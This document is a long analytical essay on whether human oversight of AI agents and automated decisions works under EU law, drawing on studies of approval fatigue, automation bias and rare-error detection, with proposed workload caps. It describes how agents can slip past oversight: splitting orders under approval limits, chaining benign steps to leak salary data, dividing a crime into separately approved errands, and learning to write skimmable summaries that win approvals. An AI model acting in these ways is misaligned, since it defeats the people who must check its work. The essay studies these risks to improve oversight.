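The most cautious answer is to count each step as a decision. At two minutes per step, reviewing all 425 would take just over 14 hours. A manager could read the 200 applications in ten hours at three minutes each, so the company would have little reason to use the agent unless its reviewers approved most steps without looking at them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people tend to approve agents' requests without checking them. The person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and has to keep answering requests for permission. After many requests, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge a request properly, they would need to keep track of the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions, but agents produce this material faster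 than anyone can meaningfully review it.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, hasty approvals could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then examine the agents' work even less. This is a hypothesis in a position paper that draws on other people's research, so a developer's published figures on what users actually do are important.

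The figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files, and users could switch off all these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users responded.

| Behaviour of Claude Code users | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
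| Plans that users rejected when the agent presented them for approval | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission requests switched off | 25% |
| Users who had ever bypassed requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

Most of the commands were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

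Approval fatigue plausibly explains that decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Shorter shifts or more frequent breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. They did know that they were being evaluated, though not on what. A recruiter might also do better with rejection emails, which are easier to read than shell commands.

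Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It used them to justify replacing most permission requests with software that checks each action, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. The software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to 943, a very small gain for interrupting people dozens of times a session.

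Since mid-August, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the software check by default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing only the steps that affect somebody

A company could instead review only the steps with legal or similarly significant effects, as the wording of Article 22 suggests. In the hiring example, this might mean checking each of the 192 rejections before the email goes out. At three minutes each, that takes 9 hours and 36 minutes, only 24 minutes less than reading all the applications, because the agent rejects nearly everybody. Reviewing only significant steps would save far more time in a task where few steps have such effects.

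This approach also misses harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose the agent asks for "recent" experience in the advertisement, treats a career break of more than a year as a lack of recent experience, and offers chat interviews only in the early evening. An employer could defend each choice, but together they would exclude many parents returning to work. A reviewer who checked one rejection would find that the applicant did lack recent experience. Parents who read the advertisement and didn't apply would have no rejection to review.

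*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains why such combinations are hard to catch. The model chooses each step as it goes, so the same agent may do the same task in different ways, and what a step means for oversight depends on the steps before it. For example, an agent may have a good reason to look up the salary range for a job in the payroll database, and a good reason to email an outside recruiter. If it does both in that order, it could send confidential salaries out of the company, and a person who reviews only the email may not know where the figures came from.

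Suppose a company requires a manager to approve orders above €10,000, and its agent buys €48,000 of laptops in six orders of €8,000. The agent may not be trying to avoid the manager, since the cheapest supplier may limit order sizes. No single order needs approval, although the purchase as a whole should. A cap on the agent's total spending would catch this, but it limits the agent's authority without requiring anyone to review a decision. Article 22 would not help, because buying laptops from a company is not a decision about an individual.

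Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an extreme case in which an agent hires several people through online labour platforms and gives each of them one part of a crime, without telling any of them its purpose. The scenarios are hypothetical, but Krook describes a platform, RentAHuman, that already lets agents hire people for errands. One posting asked somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a door in Barcelona. If an agent split a crime into errands like this, an overseer who approved each one separately could easily find nothing wrong with any of them.

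### Reviewing the whole task

The remaining option is to treat the whole task as one decision. This works best when somebody can check the result without following the agents' steps. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

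That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. A person who watched one agent at a time for 1,760 hours a year would need 500 years to observe them all. That figure is an upper bound, because some agents may not have run the whole time and one person might be able to follow several at once. Nobody had to watch the agents to establish that the proof was right, because software could check the finished proof. That check would not reveal whether an agent had done something unauthorised along the way, such as entering an outside computer system.

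No software can check a shortlist of bookkeepers in the same way, so somebody has to look at how the agent produced it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the related changes together. In the hiring example, the manager could compare the scores of all 200 applicants and might notice that people with career breaks scored badly. The Claude Code figures give this some support, since users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans.

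Approving a plan also gives limited control over what follows, because the agent chooses its actual steps later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reviewing the completed work avoids this problem but may come too late. If the agent has already sent the rejection emails, the best applicants may have accepted other jobs by the time the manager finds the mistake. The company could hold the emails until the manager has finished the review, but this would delay them.

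Even then, the manager may approve the shortlist without considering the applicant ranked 57th. The UK's data protection regulator treats rejections as solely automated when a manager only glances at the candidates, and approving a list of eight other people gives this applicant even less consideration. Reviewing the whole task can therefore be good oversight of the agent without giving this applicant any human review.

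The company also decides how large a task is. It could ask the agent to fill one vacancy or to handle all recruitment for a year. If each task needs one review, the second instruction replaces perhaps 50 reviews with one. An agent that recruits continuously might never finish, so a review at the end would never happen. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 limits how much work an organisation may combine into a single task.

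### Adding the steps together under Article 22

Some lawyers think Article 22 can apply to a long series of steps. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues for a cumulative reading, in which the article applies if automated steps that are individually minor have a significant effect together. An organisation could not then avoid the article by dividing a decision into small steps. The SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision when lenders draw strongly on it, supports this reading.

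National cases support it too. In Italy, Deliveroo's software ranked riders, and the ranking determined who could get peak-hour delivery slots. No single slot was decisive, but the pattern affected riders' earnings, and Italy's data protection authority applied Article 22. Amsterdam's district court found Ola's automated fines significant enough for the article to apply, but not Uber's allocation of individual rides, whose economic effects it considered short-term.

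Mike uses these cases to derive a test that separates missing one opportunity from being judged in a way that affects future ones. Under this test, Article 22 applies when the software marks down a driver, who may then get fewer rides for months, but not when a driver simply isn't offered a particular ride.

The test suits platforms that deal with the same people every day better than it suits the hiring agent. If the agent keeps the 57th applicant's low score and uses it for later vacancies, the score clearly affects future opportunities. If the company deletes all scores after filling the job, the applicant has arguably missed only one opportunity. Yet the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment as an example of a significant decision. Mike also argues that filtering can be significant when it systematically keeps certain groups of applicants from reaching a human reviewer, even if no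 single rejection seems important. Applicants would need data about other people to prove this, and Mike accepts that the main difficulty for claimants is evidence rather than legal principle.

A cumulative reading therefore helps establish that the law applies, but it doesn't reduce the amount of review or identify what the reviewer should examine. Mike cites the legal scholar Sarra's view that a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a person intervened in that individual decision in a way that could determine the outcome, and that general monitoring is not enough. On this view, the company would need a person to assess each of the 192 rejected applicants separately, or it would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions.

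Impact assessments may suit agents better, because they can cover a whole process without anyone having to identify a single decision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that when the GDPR requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assess the risks to people's data, the AI Act requires the deployer to use the information supplied by the provider. Mike suggests that such assessments should consider effects that accumulate over time, and could set a level of impact at which a person has to intervene. An assessment of the hiring agent might, for instance, require the company to compare results for people with and without career breaks after every 500 applications.

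### What the Commission has published on agents

Nannini and colleagues argue that existing EU law covers agents in principle. The AI Act does not define agents, but they meet every part of its definition of an AI system. Which duties apply depends on the field an agent is used in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. A recruitment agent is therefore a high-risk system, and both Article 14 of the Act and Article 22 of the GDPR are relevant to it.

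The European Commission takes a similar view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which says the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" but calls the Commission's thinking on them "only preliminary". The European Commission (2026) also mentions agents in a press release on its transparency guidelines, but the guidelines are about making AI systems that interact with people more transparent, not about how to oversee them.

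The most relevant text is a paragraph in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems from May 2026. If several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would treat them as one system when judging whether they are high-risk. The same would apply to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could not split the hiring agent into a CV reader, a ranking tool and an email writer, then claim that each is too minor for the Act's strictest duties.

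In effect, the Commission looks at the whole task to decide whether Article 14 applies. This closes a loophole, but it doesn't settle which of the agent's outputs a person should interpret once the article applies. The draft still refers to "an individual decision" that the linked systems influence, so it relies on the same assumption as the law it explains.

Another paragraph allows exemptions for preparatory functions that are separable and don't materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. The hiring agent's calendar tool only arranges times, so a provider that assessed it by itself could easily think it qualifies and miss that the early-evening interviews in the earlier example helped exclude parents.

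Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is practical because the inventory lists kinds of action, and the hiring agent has seven kinds whether 200 people apply or 20,000. An inventory would not by itself show which combinations of actions are harmful, so the provider would also have to test whole sequences.

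The same paper concludes, more strictly, that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. On this argument, existing law covers these agents, but providers cannot lawfully put them on the market once the high-risk rules apply.

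## Whether the reviewer can still recognise errors

Time and staff help only if reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one. A manager could spend a whole day on a bad shortlist and still approve it because nothing in it looks wrong. Oversight rules usually require reviewers to be competent and trained, on the implicit assumption that this will be enough for them to recognise errors.

The assumption that reviewers can recognise errors gets weaker as AI improves. A better system makes fewer mistakes, so its reviewers rarely see one and have more reason to trust it. They also get less practice at doing the work themselves, and the output may be so sophisticated that they could check it only by starting again.

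### Automation bias

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

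| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the suggestions, and doctors might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often. Other studies find much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that 9.0% of the American public and 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy followed incorrect AI advice. Rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. The doctors who had the assessment evidently did not copy it, though they may have ignored it.

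The bias depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which is one aim of Article 14 of the AI Act. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided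 how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

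Despite this warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic system, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

The professionals still often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever system they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

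This is discouraging for human oversight because the professionals rejected a great deal of useful advice but still absorbed enough of the system's bias to change who got the job or the loan. They had only 12 decisions to make, so volume was not the cause. The result also supports Laux and Ruschemeier's view that warning overseers is not enough.

The experiment is an imperfect test of oversight, because the researchers paid the professionals for choosing high performers and did not ask them to look for discrimination. An overseer with that task might do better, but real recruiters have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

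### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Many oversight rules give a person the final say in the hope that person and machine together will do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

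People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When people were better at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In one of the experiments, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. Giving people the final say therefore led to 40 more errors per 1,000 reviews than using the AI alone. The same researchers also ran a test with bird photographs, where people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

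If that is right, a rule that gives people the final say improves accuracy while reviewers are better than the AI, but tends to reduce it once the AI overtakes them. The rule can therefore become harmful even if nobody changes it or works less carefully.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence weighs against one possible explanation, that people were learning to work with AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

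AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this second analysis, and researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong. The pattern is still convincing because it matches the 2024 result. The second analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that the division of labour was the cause.

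Neither average is enough to decide whether a particular system needs a human reviewer. Accuracy scores usually count all errors equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers the score may still be worth having if they prevent the few errors that would ruin somebody's life.

### Loss of skill

People learn to recognise errors largely by doing the work. A benefits officer who has decided thousands of claims knows what an odd payslip looks like. If software decides the claims for ten years, many of the experienced officers will retire, and their successors will only have checked the software's results. Even if they have completed every training course, the successors may be unable to decide a difficult claim themselves.

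There is less direct evidence that reviewers lose the ability to recognise errors than there is for automation bias. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* discusses the concern that trainee doctors will reason less well if they treat AI as an answer machine, but many of the warnings it cites come from opinion pieces and surveys.

In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did hardly better than inexperienced ones when the suggestions were right, but were correct more than twice as often when the suggestions were wrong. An organisation whose staff lost their experience might therefore notice almost no change on ordinary days, because the loss would mainly affect cases in which the machine was wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment shows that experience matters but not that using AI erodes it.

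### Errors too rare to notice

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. The main result, as reported by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, was that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

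The table assumes that reviewers of AI decisions behave in the same way. It compares a system that gets half its cases wrong with one that gets 1% wrong. The last column shows what happens if cheaper decisions then raise the volume twentyfold.

| | Poor system | Better system | Better system, 20 times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Errors | 5,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
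| Share of errors the reviewers miss | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 350 | 30 | 600 |

Reviewers of the better system miss a much larger share of its errors, but the public is safer because 30 errors get through instead of 350. A regulator who judged oversight only by the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that the poor system was safer.

This gain disappears if the volume grows about twelvefold, and 600 errors get through at twenty times the volume. Each person's risk of an uncorrected error is still only 0.3%, compared with 3.5% under the poor system. Whether society is worse off therefore depends on what the extra decisions are. If they give people loans they could not otherwise have applied for, 600 errors may be acceptable. If they are extra fraud investigations, the better system may harm more people than the poor one did.

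Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of mammograms there showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. When six of them later reviewed the same 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The clinic and the test session differed in other ways, but the researchers argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

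A particular kind of error can occur far less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A capable AI system might make many different mistakes, each as rare as the items players usually missed.

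In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people remained about as able to distinguish them from their surroundings but became much more reluctant to report them. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to mind wandering as an explanation for missed targets, based on an experiment with 60 people.

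This reluctance is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. For a benefits agency, that would mean reviewers overturning more correct decisions.

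### From image search to legal review

Wolfe's percentages come from visual search, so they may not apply to someone reviewing a refused loan. Even within medical imaging, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that gave people feedback after each image. Loan reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, which suggests a smaller effect for them. In some judgment tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen their idea of what counts as an example as real ones become rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees an unfair refusal might start to object to fair ones.

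Legal review could also be harder than the laboratory task, because an unfair refusal can take many forms, whereas people searching an image know what the target looks like. Reviewers also see the machine's answer before they reach their own, which adds automation bias. The finding that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare seems a reasonable guide to legal review, but the figure of 30% is only an illustration.

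### Work that a reviewer would have to redo

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues in four steps that public services cannot have both the productivity gains of general-purpose AI and proper human review of its output. The argument comes from British policing and concerns reviewers who are alert and experienced but still can't check an output without redoing the work.

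1. A narrow tool produces something like a score for how well two faces match, and tests have established how accurate it is. The officer does not have to check the tool's workings, only whether the score makes sense given what else the officer knows.
2. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself. It can summarise a case file in the kind of fluent text that an analyst would otherwise have written.
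3. To find an error in that text, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
4. Reviewers who can do this don't need the model. Those who can't must repeat the work that it was supposed to save.

A police force therefore saves time only to the extent that it relaxes its review. Relins and Birks add that fluent writing is a poor guide to quality. They cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They also don't think a force can simply reserve careful review for serious cases, because a summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether somebody needs protection. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are adequate ways to evaluate it.

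A reviewer can find errors without doing the whole analysis. Suppose a detective needs five hours to read 300 pages of witness statements and two more to write a summary. An AI system writes the summary instead, with 40 references to pages in the statements. Checking each reference takes two minutes and reveals any invented or distorted statement. The full check takes 80 minutes, which saves the detective more than five and a half hours.

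This check would not reveal that the summary leaves out an alibi on page 212. To find the omission, the detective would have to read all 300 pages, and would save at most the two hours of writing. Relins and Birks are right that most of the time savings depend on not looking for omissions, but they go too far in suggesting that a detective who reviews carefully saves no time.

### Tasks that are easy to check, and AI that helps

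Some work is much easier to check than to produce. The Navier–Stokes proof was one example, and a lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited judgment exists. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem without AI. In other cases, explanations can increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Human review therefore tends to be least reliable on work that software can't check either.

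A stronger objection to Relins and Birks is that AI can help with the review. A second system could search the 300 pages for facts missing from the summary and give the detective ten passages to consider. That might take half an hour and could well find the alibi. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, software caught far more of them than people did.

But AI reviewers have weaknesses of their own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI models checking compliance work. Some models confidently rejected correct results when the work came with an elaborate record of the steps behind it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers, apparently AI models, let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when they overrated the drafter. Whenever they looked up the relevant line, they corrected the figure.

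The detective also depends on the second system making different mistakes from the first. If both treat the alibi as unimportant, the detective never sees it. AI assistance can greatly extend what a person can review, but someone still has to test the assistant on files whose omissions are known.

### If the person is there for another reason

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has always had purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists nine roles for the person in the loop, some of which depend on recognising errors much more than others.

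| Role | What the person is there to do | Need to recognise errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix mistakes, bias or a poor fit with the situation | High |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system if it fails | High for serious failures |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | High, if the reasons are to be sound |
| Dignitary | Treat those affected as people and not as data | Moderate |
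| Accountability | Bear responsibility | High, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Represent human involvement or human values | Low |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Low |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human being | None |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Moderate |

This reply works better for some laws than for others. Article 14 of the AI Act has the stated aim of reducing risks, and a person who can't recognise a dangerous output does not help do that. Article 22 of the GDPR seems to be based more on dignity, judging by the Commission's 1990 explanation of its predecessor. Corrêa and colleagues likewise connect human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination.

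An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if software would decide it more accurately. Human review could lead to more wrong decisions, judging by the evidence on people and AI working together. A legislature is entitled to accept more errors in exchange for a human hearing, but it should do so openly and not promise that human review will also reduce errors. Treating applicants with dignity also requires more than having a person present. If an applicant says that the software misread their income, a reviewer who doesn't understand the output can listen politely but can't answer the objection.

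In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look good without showing what the person achieves. They suggest asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. A company that gave dignity as its reason for involving a person could answer by showing that applicants had a real conversation with someone who could change the result.

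Responsibility is hard to separate from the ability to recognise errors. Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was supposed to watch the road throughout, so the late alert does not by itself excuse them. But a company that gives someone a dull task at which people predictably fail shares responsibility for the failure.

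A reviewer of AI decisions can end up in the same position without any emergency. Suppose a reviewer correctly approves 9,999 benefit decisions, then approves a wrong one that most trained people would also have missed. The agency can name the reviewer who signed it, and the claimant may get an apology and the money. Disciplining the reviewer would not make the next such error easier to see.

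## Drafting rules that tie AI use to human capacity

Lawmakers could fix many oversight rules by allowing AI use only where people have the capacity to oversee it. They could require enough staff for the volume of decisions, cap each reviewer's cases, demand proof that oversight works, make organisations pause the AI when reviewers fall behind, or ban uses that nobody can oversee. The model clauses below are illustrations, not existing law. Each is applied to the benefits agency from the earlier examples, which has 40 reviewers for 40,000 claims a day and where a review takes six minutes.

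### Enough staff for the volume

> An illustrative clause could read, "An agency may put into effect no more decisions a day than its reviewers can properly examine. It must publish its calculation of this limit, including the minutes allowed for each review, and repeat the calculation whenever the volume of decisions rises by a tenth."

Under this clause the agency must either hire 627 more reviewers or cut its output to 2,400 claims a day. The Platform Work Directive's duty to have "sufficient" staff is similar but includes no calculation. Publication matters because the agency chooses the review time. If it enters 21.6 seconds instead of six minutes, its current 40 reviewers are enough, and the clause has no effect unless somebody objects to the figure.

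Hiring may also fail to keep up. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if the reviewers' workload grows by a fixed percentage a year while the organisation adds a fixed number of staff, the workload always overtakes them. In the simplest case, where an organisation starts with *s* times the staff it needs and hires nobody else, overload arrives after

years until overload = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

where *g* is the yearly growth in workload. At 30% growth, an agency that doubles an adequate staff is short again after 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in workload buys only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time left. A law that slows the growth of volume therefore does more in the long run than one that only adds reviewers.

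This calculation is not a forecast, and no volume grows at 30% for ever. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes places such as hospitals with a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload. If an agency's claims rise slowly, one large round of hiring could be enough for many years.

### A cap on each reviewer's cases

American law has for decades capped the workloads of people who check cell samples for signs of cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories that gave the people screening cervical smears an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes how the report opened the way to a 1988 law and a limit of 100 slides a day.

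Under the current regulation in the eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. They must spread that maximum over at least eight hours, which averages at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50. Supervisors also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases that the screener called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories must not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

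> An illustrative clause could read, "A reviewer may decide no more than 60 claims a day, over at least six hours of review. The agency must not treat this limit as a target, and must set a lower limit for a reviewer with too many errors in rechecked cases."

With a daily cap, the agency could no longer make its staffing look sufficient by shortening each review. A cap also seems better than a minimum time per case, because it lets a reviewer spend two minutes on an easy claim and 20 on a hard one. A reviewer can meet a minimum time just by leaving the file open.

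Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, considers the cap one of the main reasons why screening improved after 1988, when some laboratories had set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. This is an expert's opinion about a period with several other reforms, so it can't show how much the cap contributed. Her account and that of Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, also reveal what can go wrong:

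- According to Moriarty, regulators chose the numbers "without any scientific backing".
- Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit, so supervisors rarely used their power to lower it.
- Moriarty saw a danger that laboratories would treat the maximum as a quota, although she knew of none that did.
- Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach. He found breaches with a calculator, and the laboratory then had to rescreen every slide from that day.

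In 2003 regulators approved a device that picks out suspicious areas of a slide, and set the cap at 200 slides a day for screeners who used it. Under a counting rule clarified in 2010, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the device selected, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide. The American Society of Cytopathology has recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day by this count. According to the pathology magazine CAP Today, the society called the legal limits for machine-assisted screening "extremely high" and warned that they may lead screeners to miss more disease. In August, New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a limit of 80 for gynecologic slides.

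Others want a looser rule. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, ASCT (2012), a professional body for screeners, pointed out that the cap predates automated screening and asked for flexibility as technology changes. In July 2026, the responsible agencies invited comments on whether to update the laboratory rules for AI and other developments, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance* (2026). A cap on AI review would face the same pressure each time a better tool appeared. Its drafters could allow increases in the cap only with evidence that reviewers still catch as many errors at the higher pace.

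A cap protects reviewers' attention but doesn't stop the queue from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that a hard limit on review time keeps reviewers' load bounded however much work arrives, but that the backlog grows without end if work keeps arriving faster than they can finish it. At the agency, 37,600 claims a day would go unreviewed. After 20 working days, the backlog would be 752,000 claims, which would take more than 300 working days to review, but claimants have a right to a decision within a reasonable time.

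### Proof that oversight works

Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm before it does so. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

He also objects that these policies make faulty systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. After a mistaken face match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

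Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight. It starts from the presumption that human oversight does not work, which an agency must rebut with evidence. The agency first explains in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision. It must then support any planned human oversight with experiments, first on ordinary people, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then on the staff who would use the system. The agency may go ahead only if the experiments show that people can do the oversight and that their decisions improve. It must also plan how to monitor the oversight after launch, because people's behaviour changes over time.

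The public or an elected body then has to approve the report. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public discussion. If the system later causes harm, the debate is about why leaders adopted it, and it is harder to blame a clerk who missed an error.

A clause could read, "An agency may not use the system until an independent tester has shown that the agency's reviewers, working at the intended pace, detect at least 80% of serious errors and overturn no more than 2% of correct decisions."

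Regulators could instead rely on a checklist. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as whether overseers have had training, have been told about automation bias, and have a stop button. The agency could tick all three while its staff spend 21.6 seconds on each claim. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more detailed questions for Article 14 of the AI Act, including whether a person remains in control of individual decisions and what level of AI literacy overseers need. An employer could give good answers to both questions without counting how many applications each overseer handles.

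An empirical test would measure whether overseers monitoring the system for a set period notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Langer and colleagues accept that such a test needs specialists in human behaviour, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat it after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the methods and running an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. The agency's checklist, however, would give a clear but misleading answer, so high volume alone should trigger a test.

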